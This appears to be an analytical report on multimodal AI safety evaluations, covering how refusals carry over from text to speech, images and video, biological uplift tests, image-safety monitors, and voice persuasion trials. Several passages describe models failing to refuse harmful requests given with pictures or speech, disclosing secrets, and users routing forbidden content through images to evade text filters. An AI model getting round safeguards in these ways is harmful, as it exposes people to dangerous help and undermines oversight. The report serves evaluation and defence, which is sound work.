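In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech by giving it the same safety tests in text and in synthetic speech, scoring only the words of its replies. GPT-4o scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio for avoiding unsafe answers, and 0.81 and 0.82 for answering acceptable requests. OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred well, which was a fair conclusion for clear synthetic speech.

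The small difference still matters if the model can provide dangerous information, because unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase was due to chance. The test also left out background noise and interruptions, for which OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence of weaker refusals.

In 2026, OpenAI built two new sets of tests for GPT-Live. One used recordings of real users, and the other used difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older Advanced Voice model in the six categories that both sets covered. A higher score means safer responses.

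| Category | Real users: older model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: older model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

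Some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour may come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI built the real-user tests around cases in which its older voice models had not responded well. If two models are equally safe but make different mistakes, the second will do better on prompts chosen because the first got them wrong. OpenAI aimed the synthetic prompts at its existing models' weak points too, so the results on that set don't show how much of the gain is real. OpenAI also warns that neither set shows how often the models fail in ordinary use.

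The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the real-user prompts, which is more worrying because that choice of prompts should have favoured the newer model. The fall was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, and the score on synthetic prompts rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The real-user result probably deserves more weight for this harm. OpenAI points out that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that people may keep steering the model towards an unsafe reply.

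These tests have a larger gap as evidence on whether refusals carry over from text to voice, because OpenAI compared one voice system with another and published no text scores for the same prompts. It had also trained the GPT-Live models themselves to respond safely and let them delegate work to its other models during the tests. The results are good evidence that a developer can build a voice product with strong refusals, but they don't show what would happen if a developer relied on text training alone.

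It is also unclear whether the model received the users' recordings or only transcripts of them. OpenAI describes transcribing the recordings, then generating the model's response and grading it. The transcripts may have been only for the grader, but if the model received them instead of the audio, the real-user tests would have left out tone and background noise.

### Independent tests of speech

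*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on the same harmful requests as text, as clear synthetic speech and as speech in varied voices and accents, some of it with background sound. This comparison is missing for GPT-Live. In English, Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the requests in text, 92.1% in clear speech and 92.3% in varied speech. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused about 98% in every form. Among the models that accepted both text and speech, the largest fall in the refusal rate from text to speech was about one percentage point in English and just over four in Chinese.

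These results support OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4o and extend it to several other companies' models. They also reduce some of the concern about noise, though the researchers added background sound to only 30% of the varied recordings and kept it quieter than the speaker. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found only small differences between speech and text. Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech, and Alibaba's Qwen2 to text.

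A developer that finds no difference between refusals in text and in speech may still have a model that refuses too few attacks in both. When Wang and colleagues used known single-message attacks in English, Gemini 3 Pro refused only 24.3% of them in text and 29.4% in speech.

Some of a single model's rules also carried over from text better than others. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat or reformat passwords, account numbers and similar secrets, it disclosed them 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clear speech. The invented company therefore can't assume from tests on spoken requests for fraud that its assistant's refusals in biology will hold up equally well.

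The worst results came when the words were harmless and only the speaker's voice indicated a risk. In one test, a child asked for help with something that needs an adult, such as using a power drill. The audio version of GPT-4o answered directly every time. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of cases, although it recognised a child 83.1% of the time when researchers asked it directly. When they stated in writing that the speaker was a child, it responded appropriately 85% of the time. Gemini had learned the right behaviour from text and could usually recognise a child's voice, but it often failed to apply that behaviour when the voice was the only clue.

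### Independent tests of images and video

Refusals hold less well when requests include images. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 972 harmful requests, each with a text-only version and a version that combined text with a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.0% of the text-only versions and 57.0% of those with pictures. Gemini 3 Flash refused 69.0% and 46.9%, respectively.

Trouble understanding the picture version doesn't explain most of the missing refusals. The researchers had two models compare the versions, and both judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs matched in meaning. The researchers also examined the replies in which the four open models didn't refuse. On average, 92% of those replies dealt with the harmful request at least partly.

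Pan and colleagues tested more combinations, converting 972 requests into 24 forms using text, images, speech and video, and giving them to 11 models. They counted a reply only if the model had shown, by answering a separate question, that it understood the input. The table shows refusal rates from all three studies.

| Model | Tested by | Text | Speech | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
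| Qwen3-Omni | Wang and colleagues | 98.0% | 98.2% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Wang and colleagues | 82.5% | 92.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wang and colleagues | 89.3% | 92.2% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 69.0% | Not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 83.0% | Not tested | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Zhang and colleagues | 76.2% | Not tested | 49.3% |
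| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Pan and colleagues | 66.5% | 38.7% | 28.3% |

The studies used different requests, so only figures within the same row can be compared. Gemini 3 Flash refused slightly more often in speech than in text, but much less often when a picture was present. MiniCPM-o's refusals fell sharply in speech, so speech cannot be assumed to be always safe. However, Pan and colleagues combined the speech with written text, while Wang and colleagues did not.

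More capable models also did worse with combined inputs. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests in a single modality, 19.8% in two and 27.5% in three. Its refusal rates were 76.4%, 57.4% and 63.5%, respectively. Refusals and harmful answers both rose between two modalities and three because fewer replies were neither. A developer that counts only refusals would miss that increase in harmful answers.

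There is less evidence on video alone. Pan and colleagues included video in ten of their 24 forms, but their main results average it with images and speech. The invented company could use these results to justify testing its live camera, but not to estimate how often the assistant would refuse.

A model's refusals may also depend on the form of its output. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that work with both text and images. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 6.2% of tests when asked for text and 26.4% when asked for a picture. The two sets of tests covered different harmful scenarios, which may explain some of the gap. Comparing only text answers avoids this problem, and there GPT-5's rate rose from 6.2% for typed requests to 12.7% when it had to combine text with a picture to understand the request.

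### What refusal rates leave out

All these studies test safeguards, not capabilities, so even perfect transfer of refusals from text would not show what a model could do without them. A model could get GPT-4o's score of 0.93 whether it knew almost nothing about pathogens or as much as a virologist.

The two kinds of result still have to be read together, because the more harm a model could do, the more reliable its refusals need to be. A two-point drop in speech mattered little for GPT-4o in biology, where OpenAI rated it Low, but would deserve much more attention in a model rated High.

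The independent studies also concentrate on more ordinary harms. Pan and colleagues' eight categories include fraud, malware and physical harm, but none is specifically for biological weapons. If a developer has trained its biology refusals more thoroughly and added special filters, the general figures would be too pessimistic. But the password results show that refusals can transfer well for most harmful requests and badly for one kind. Before releasing the camera, the invented company needs to send forbidden biology requests with images to the finished assistant. It also has to show failed cultures to a version that doesn't refuse, to find out what the camera adds.

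## Biological uplift from image and video input and from generated images

Image and video input could make an assistant more useful to a beginner in a laboratory, because much of biology is hard to learn from text. A written protocol may include the instruction to wait until the cells look healthy, which doesn't help someone who has never seen healthy cells. Biologists call this kind of practical know-how tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that learning it, along with learning to troubleshoot, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to produce a known biological threat. An experienced colleague would help by looking at the dish, and a model that accepts photographs or video might do the same.

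Generated images could help a novice because a labelled diagram can show the arrangement of equipment or the order of steps more clearly than a page of instructions. A filter that reads only text can't check what the diagram contains. OpenAI has tested this risk twice, using very different methods.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, runs the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known test of models on laboratory problems with pictures. The test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical virology work. It concentrates on methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and leaves out openly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public biology tests that developers use most.

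Virologists with doctorates, or close to finishing them, wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model earns the point only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

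Virologists also score low under this marking. The 36 who took the test averaged 22.1%, and a score of 30.8% was enough to beat 78% of them. These scores don't measure how often virologists misjudge experiments, because missing one statement in ten would lose them the whole point, and at work they could ask a colleague.

Models overtook the experts some time ago. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker of test results, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became the first model to beat every expert SecureBio had tested, and GPT-5.5 became the second. OpenAI's next flagship did slightly better still, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

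| Who took the test | Date | Source of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 virologists | 2025 | SecureBio | 22.1% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | TakeOverBench | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | SecureBio | About 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio, in OpenAI's card | 57.8% |
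| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | 55.8% |

The two scores for Astra differ partly because the testers treat refusals differently. SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refuses. OpenAI's 55.8% counts only the questions Astra answered correctly, and the figure rises to 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit because a model that refuses may well know the answer.

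Results from 2025 are harder to place in the table. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that all the models tested, led by o3, beat an average human score of 40% on 350 questions from SecureBio. A year later OpenAI again used 350 questions but gave the experts' average as 22.1%. A change in the marking is the most likely explanation, because all-or-nothing marking lowers everyone's score. It therefore helps to check the human scores before comparing model scores in system cards from different years.

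Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and earlier Gemini models on the test, although the new model was clearly better at several other biology tasks.

### How much of the score comes from the pictures

A high score shows that a model can solve laboratory problems, some of which come with a picture, but not how much the pictures helped. The overall score combines questions with and without pictures, and every question also has a long written description.

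The images matter to many of the questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gave results for only the 107 text-only questions, well under half of the test, because the other 172 needed an image. That is reasonable for a model that accepts only text, but if someone later adds image input to Beam, the old score won't cover the image questions, which the model could then attempt.

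SecureBio also plots scores on a text-only part of the test. Subtracting one score from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of the images, because the two parts cover different things. If models did worse on questions with images, they might be bad at reading images, or the virologists might have added images to their hardest problems.

OpenAI's system cards have the same limitation. The company uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold in biology, and mentions images in only one of them. For each test it sets an indicative threshold, based on how well experts do.

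| Test | Images | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | In some questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | None mentioned | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | None mentioned | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | None mentioned | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

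Astra passed three of the four tests once OpenAI allowed for refusals, and two of those three use only text. OpenAI would therefore probably have rated it High in biology even if it couldn't process images. A model's ability to read photographs could affect its rating much more in future, because OpenAI is considering retiring those two tests, which it thinks may be so easy that they no longer distinguish between its newest models. Without them, the virology test, which includes photographs, would be the only one of the current four that Astra passes.

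The tests of safeguards cover biology in pictures even less. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published results for forbidden requests that combined text with an image, but only for hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. It also left conversations with images or other media out of its forecast of how often the model would produce forbidden content after release. The published tests are sensible for ordinary harms, but they don't show whether someone could get help with a pathogen by photographing the problem.

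### The comparison that would settle it

The invented company could test what its camera adds by giving the model the same problem twice, once with a photograph and once with a written description. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the description. A virologist looking at a spoiled culture would mention the details that matter, and the model might then do as well as it would with the photograph. A novice might write only that the liquid had gone cloudy, in which case the photograph might help the model much more.

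So the company should collect descriptions from both novices and experts. If the model does no better with the photograph than with the novice's description, image input adds little. If it does better than with the novice's description but only as well as with the expert's, the photograph is making up for the novice's inability to describe what they see. That would be uplift for the people OpenAI's High threshold is about. Better results with the photograph than with even the expert's description would be more worrying still, because the photograph would then contain useful information that people don't manage to put into words.

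Neither OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra nor SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 includes this comparison. It wouldn't be expensive, because the virology questions and photographs already exist and it needs no laboratory or dangerous material. The extra work would be to recruit some people without training, ask them to describe each picture, and run the model again.

In the Virology Capabilities Test, an expert wrote the text around each picture. The model therefore gets background that a novice would leave out, and its score probably overstates how well it would answer a novice's question. The test may also understate how much a camera would help a novice, because a picture adds less to an expert's careful account than to a vague one.

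Models have become better at reading scientific images since GPT-4o, which often got complicated figures wrong. In April 2026, an expert at SecureBio showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both correctly and judged their significance well. This is one expert's experience with two figures, not a measurement, but it makes it much harder to reuse the argument in GPT-4V's footnote that image input adds nothing important in biology.

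### A trial with 153 novices

Test questions can't show whether a person would succeed at hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

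Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory, on harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given a goal, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

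When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean a model made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures, even where few people finished.

Participants in this trial could give the models images as well as text. They had smartphones, and their training before the study covered the models' ability to read images. About 60% of the AI group uploaded images for a model to analyse. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's systems and would have missed anyone who sent images only to Claude.

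People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that images don't help. The estimated effect was close to zero, with a range wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. More importantly, participants chose when to send photographs. People may send more of them when their cells are dying, which would hide a real benefit. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign who could use images.

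The trial also had little power to detect a moderate benefit, because so few participants completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Better image understanding wouldn't always have helped where the models failed. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, errors that a photograph of the bench would do little to correct. The AI group had its clearest advantage in growing cells, which depends much more on judging by eye. This fits the idea that models help most with visible problems, but the models also gave good step-by-step instructions for that task, which could explain the advantage just as well.

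Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and what healthy cells look like may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If so, the novices most needed to see someone else do the work. A model that generates images or video might provide that, but a camera pointed at their own work doesn't.

The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on virology questions and similar tests, so the trial is a reason not to treat those scores as a measure of uplift. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google took early results from the trial into account and called the gap between tests and real-world risk an open question. Google's outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them.

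However, the trial is already dated as evidence about current models. Participants didn't get access to GPT-5 until August 2025, and the models of 2026 do considerably better on SecureBio's tests. The trial supports the view that the models available that summer, including their ability to read photographs, gave novices modest help at most. It can't rule out that Astra would help them more.

### Live video in the laboratory

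A photograph of a spoiled culture often doesn't show the mistake that spoiled it. For example, a beginner may have touched the rim of a bottle two days earlier without noticing. A model receiving live video could point this out immediately, as a supervisor would, so live video might improve a beginner's skill more than photographs do.

The novice trial can't test this, because Hong and colleagues report uploaded images but no live video. They suggest that models may need new interfaces, such as augmented reality, to pass on practical skills to novices. They cite two examples of work toward this, LabOS, a late-2025 system that its developers present as a co-scientist able to see and work with people, and a study of AI agents that capture and share laboratory practice.

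SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a June 2025 experiment that came somewhat closer to live help. Researchers wanted to know whether a model's success at programming a laboratory robot on a computer would carry over to a real laboratory. They chose OpenAI's o4-mini-high partly for its ability to interpret images. A human assistant gave it the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and live webcam photographs of the robot's deck.

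The set-up shows that testers can use a model's vision in a real workflow, but it gives little evidence about how a novice with a phone would do. The model received still photographs, and a robot did the careful movements that beginners find difficult, without misunderstanding advice as a beginner might.

A fair test of live video would repeat the novice trial but give both groups the same model and let only one group turn on the camera. Growing cells would be a good task because it depends on what people see and because enough participants succeed for a difference to show. The test should use the system that customers get, which for live video in ChatGPT is still the older Advanced Voice, whose weaker model probably limits the risk for now.

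### Images 2.0 and the expert's judgment

OpenAI faced the risk from generated images when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026. The model could put dense, detailed text into pictures and drew on much more knowledge of the world than earlier versions. In thinking mode, it could also look things up first and produce several pictures from one prompt. These abilities make pictures more useful for teaching, but they would also make them more useful to someone trying to poison people.

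OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to check the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the images accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task.

OpenAI responded by applying safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology, without saying that it had reached that threshold. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images. A separate model that reads text and images checks everything users put into the image generator, and every image it produces, against this policy and stops the process if it finds a violation. OpenAI also uses these results to look for patterns of misuse over time, and sometimes suspends accounts.

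A user may get past a text filter with a harmless-sounding prompt, but the monitor still examines the finished picture. It also checks pictures that users upload for editing, so someone can't simply provide half of a dangerous diagram and ask the model to complete it.

OpenAI assembled 772 images in the biological risk category to test the monitor. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its live text filters. Recall is the share of forbidden images that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of the images it flags that are forbidden. OpenAI doesn't give either figure for images or for text, so outsiders can't tell how accurate either system is.

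If all 772 images broke the rules, precision would have to be perfect, because every alarm would be correct. OpenAI presumably used some harmless images as well, but the card doesn't mention them. Without knowing how many there were and what they showed, outsiders can't judge how often the monitor would block an ordinary textbook diagram.

The expert's review was still a good test for its purpose. The expert examined the pictures themselves, which are what is new about an image model, and one accurate picture is enough to show that the model can produce one. A written exam could not have shown this. OpenAI also acted on the finding, although it could have dismissed it as a few isolated cases.

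The review can't establish uplift. The expert judged whether the pictures were accurate, but an accurate picture can still add nothing to the search results it came from. No novice tried to use the pictures, and OpenAI doesn't describe comparing them with what the same novice could find in a textbook or get from a language model in words.

It would also help to know the number of prompts and pictures, because "limited cases" could mean two in ten or two in a thousand. OpenAI relied on one expert, and another might have applied a different standard. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used thinking mode, which could greatly affect the accuracy results because it lets the model look things up. Another company couldn't repeat the test from this description, and OpenAI itself would have trouble using it to tell whether the next model was more dangerous.

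### Images 2.5 and answers written inside a picture

For ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September, OpenAI used a test score instead of the expert's judgment. It gave the new image models, Sunburst and Flare, the questions from its existing biology and cybersecurity tests for language models. For each question, the model had to produce an image containing its reasoning, in a visible scratchpad, and a final answer. OpenAI marked only the final answer, using the test's usual rules.

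Neither model reached the High threshold in biology or in cybersecurity. OpenAI published no scores and didn't name the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the models came close. It still applied the biology safeguards it uses for High models, as it had for Images 2.0.

This method has advantages over the expert review. It uses questions on which OpenAI already has results from experts and language models, so a new score can be compared with theirs. The company can repeat the test in the same way on the next model. The method also tests whether someone can get dangerous knowledge from the model as an image, which matters when filters were designed for text.

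However, the test grades only the text in the image. A model could get full marks by putting a letter and a few words on a white background, and could fail despite drawing an excellent diagram of laboratory equipment. The test therefore doesn't measure what worried the expert in April. OpenAI describes Images 2.5 as better than its predecessor at accurate, well laid-out infographics, so the ability behind the April finding has probably improved. OpenAI reports no new expert review of pictures in the September card.

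The two results are consistent, because a model that lacks the knowledge to pass a virology test by itself can still draw a useful diagram of something if the user or a web search supplies the explanation.

### The cybersecurity test for Images 2.5

In April, OpenAI ran no cybersecurity test for Images 2.0, arguing that image models can't write and run code in a way that would let someone scale up attacks. It used the same argument in both releases to rule out AI self-improvement. By September it had decided that cybersecurity was worth testing. This is an improvement because the April argument didn't cover the risk that a user copies code out of a picture with ordinary software and runs it somewhere else.

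The September cybersecurity result is hard to interpret. For GPT-5.6, the tests for the High threshold gave the model a computer with hacking tools or a vulnerable web application to attack. A model that can only draw a single picture can't explore a system, see what happens and try again. OpenAI must have changed such tests heavily or chosen simpler questions, and it doesn't explain which. If it kept the tasks and removed the computer, a low score was almost certain.

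For this kind of model, though, a low score is probably also correct. Serious attacks take many steps, and someone who wants code has little reason to want it as a picture. The main exception is a user who asks for a picture because a text filter would block the same code. This exception concerns safeguards, and the card describes an image-specific policy for biology but none for cyberattacks.

### Does writing inside a picture understate ability?

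There are good reasons to think that answering in a generated image lowers a model's score. A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a difficult question, and OpenAI's tests show that scores can change with how much reasoning a model does. A picture has room for perhaps a few hundred legible words. The model also has to draw every letter correctly, and on a test without partial credit, one badly drawn letter could make a right answer wrong.

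The scratchpad might not work as intended. Written reasoning helps a language model because the model writes its answer afterwards and can build on that reasoning. If an image model forms the whole picture at once, gradually sharpening every part together, the answer can't build on the reasoning in the same way. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how Sunburst and Flare generate their pictures.

Refusals may lower the score further. For Astra, OpenAI reports a second score that counts refusals as correct answers, and the two scores differed a lot on some tests. The Images 2.5 card doesn't mention such an adjustment, or whether OpenAI switched off the image filters for the test.

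OpenAI could measure some of this loss with harmless questions. It could give the image model written answers to copy, to see how often drawing them introduces errors. It could also have a language model answer ordinary biology questions twice, once normally and once with only as much reasoning as would fit in a picture. If both losses were small, a score well below the threshold would be reassuring. If the image model miscopied a quarter of the answers, the test would measure its ability to draw text more than its knowledge of biology.

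If a stronger language model in ChatGPT works out the content and the image model only draws it, the picture can contain knowledge that the image model lacks, much as GPT-Live can rely on its flagship. Testing Sunburst alone would then understate what a user could get from the product, unless the language model refused first. Images 2.0 in thinking mode already combined reasoning, web search and drawing, so it would make sense to test the whole system as well as its parts.

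Neither of OpenAI's methods would cover a generated video that demonstrates a technique. The novices' preference for YouTube suggests that such a video could teach more effectively than a diagram. For common techniques it would add little, because good videos are already public and both groups in the trial could watch them. The risk would come from videos that demonstrate something nobody has filmed or correct a mistake the user has just made. A developer could test this by having novices learn a harmless but unfamiliar technique from a generated video, a diagram or written instructions, and counting how many succeed with each.

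OpenAI was right to keep its biology safeguards on Images 2.5, given how much the September test leaves out. Removing them would have meant giving a test of written answers more weight than the judgment of an expert who had looked at pictures. The safeguards mostly inconvenience teachers and students whose harmless diagrams the monitor blocks by mistake. OpenAI doesn't publish how often that happens.

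## Persuasion and emotional reliance in voice and video

Biology tests measure what people can learn from a model. A voice or a face might also change what they believe, or how much time they spend with the model. The invented company's assistant could persuade more customers by recommending a savings account aloud than by making the same recommendation in text. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, call the research comparing the persuasiveness of voice and text agents sparse, and the few trials that make the comparison give mixed results.

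### Why speech might persuade more, or less

A speaker's tone adds something to the words. The assistant could sound confident about a doubtful claim, or concerned about a listener who hesitates.

Speech can also make a model seem more human. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) reviews research showing that people tend to treat an agent with a body more like another person, which can affect how much they trust it. But a very realistic figure can put people off. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated their trust in voice-only agents at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and at 7.05 when the agents also appeared as a virtual human. The gap is small compared with the spread of the ratings, but it gives no sign that adding a face increases trust.

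Speed might also make a voice model more persuasive. GPT-4o answers speech about as fast as a person would, so a listener has little time to think of an objection, while someone reading a long message can stop halfway and look something up.

Text, however, can deliver more arguments in the same time, and a large text-only study suggests this matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argue about UK policies with members of the public. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half.

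Even after coaching, the debaters changed people's agreement by 4.1 fewer points on a 100-point scale than the AI did. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

If the number of claims matters this much, speech is at a disadvantage to text. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take two minutes to say, and many listeners would interrupt. Without the limits, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation. In the spoken conversations that Frantzi and colleagues ran, the model and the participant together said about 1,300 words in ten minutes, partly because the researchers capped the length of the model's replies.

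The text study also suggests that seeming human isn't enough to make an AI more persuasive. People rated the AI with limited reply length and speed 7.5 points more human-like, yet it changed their minds less. But it seemed more human only because it typed like a person, and a warm voice might have a larger effect. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, because Hackenburg and colleagues limited both at once. They didn't test short replies with almost no delay, which is how a voice assistant responds.

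A product can also avoid the trade-off. If the invented company's assistant talks while showing figures and charts on screen, its users get both the voice and the extra arguments.

### What the GPT-4o trial measured

In 2024 OpenAI ran separate studies of how persuasive GPT-4o's text and voice were, and registered the thresholds for its ratings in advance. The two studies differed in almost every way.

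| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4o produced | Articles and chatbot conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | Audio clips by people and conversations with a person |
| What it measured | Opinions on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preferences |
| Follow-up | None reported | After one week |
| Result | No more persuasive than people overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Clips had 78% of the human effect, conversations 65% |
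| Rating | Medium, just over the line | Low |

The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment couldn't influence a close election. In a second survey a week later, the effects had nearly vanished. OpenAI reports 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. Participants heard clips supporting the opposing view only after this second survey, so those clips didn't cause the decline.

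The studies behind the two ratings can't show that GPT-4o persuades less when it speaks, because they tested voice on party preference and text on opinions about a single policy. Opinions on a single policy are usually easier to change.

The voice comparison was also harder for GPT-4o, because its voice was compared with people who could hold a conversation too, while its text chatbot was compared with an article. Conversation is a considerable advantage. In the text experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

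The red teamers' fear that emotional delivery would make false claims more convincing therefore remains untested. To test it, OpenAI would have needed to have some people read GPT-4o's arguments and others hear them, then ask both groups the same questions.

The fading is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's text conversations on policy opinions remained after a month. Perhaps people forget a spoken argument sooner than a written one, or perhaps party preferences return to normal faster than policy opinions do. Even in text, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

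The trial showed that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than human speakers in 2024. That result is probably out of date, since the models of 2025 and 2026 were more persuasive than expert humans in text. It was also less reassuring than it sounds, because a campaign using a voice 65% as effective as a person could hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Trials that compare text, voice and avatars

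The study that comes closest to comparing one model across several formats is small. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 people to four groups of 23, and each group talked to a different version of an AI for seven to ten minutes. Three versions played the participant as they might be in 30 years, using text, a clone of the participant's own voice, or a talking avatar with that voice. The fourth used a neutral voice and played nobody in particular. All four ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.

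The researchers measured how closely people felt connected to their future selves. Compared with the neutral version, the cloned voice raised the score by 0.76 points, the avatar by 0.74 and text by 0.60. The differences between text, voice and avatar were not statistically significant.

With 23 people in each group, though, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference (roughly 0.8 standard deviations), so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for voice. Even the text group saw an aged portrait of themselves beside the chat.

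People also rated the three versions about equally persuasive, but such ratings can mislead. In Frantzi and colleagues' spoken trial, people rated the model about equally persuasive whichever side it argued, although it changed their opinions much more when it argued one side than when it argued the other.

The format did change what people talked about in the *Future You* trial. People who used text talked mainly about careers, while those who used the voice or avatar spent more time on personal reflection. If that holds more widely, users will tell a voice assistant more about their private lives than they would tell a text one, which could help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

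A larger trial, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), found a clearer effect. In it, 576 Americans chose between products with more or less packaging, such as two kinds of shampoo at the same price. Some then discussed sustainability with a text chatbot for at least five minutes. Others talked aloud with an avatar. For one group, the avatar was an ordinary unnamed woman, with the same facts as the chatbot and similar instructions. Everyone then chose again.

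People who talked with the ordinary avatar picked on average 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than those who used text, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.67. The text chatbot did no better than no conversation.

The cause of the difference is unclear. The avatar had a face and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing, so any of these could explain the result. The underlying models may also have differed, because the spoken sessions ran through ElevenLabs, a voice company, while a model from Anthropic wrote the chatbot's replies directly. Greater trust doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people rated the avatar and the chatbot both at 4.69 out of 7 for credibility.

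The effect was also narrow. The ordinary avatar didn't change environmental attitudes significantly more than text did, and neither version made people more willing to donate or to share climate information. About two months later, people assigned to this avatar no longer chose significantly better than those who had no conversation, although only half the participants returned. Participants chose between pictures on a screen and didn't buy anything.

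This trial is a reason for the invented company to test how a voice affects what people do, as well as what they say they believe. A company that measured only attitudes in this trial would have concluded that the avatar made no difference.

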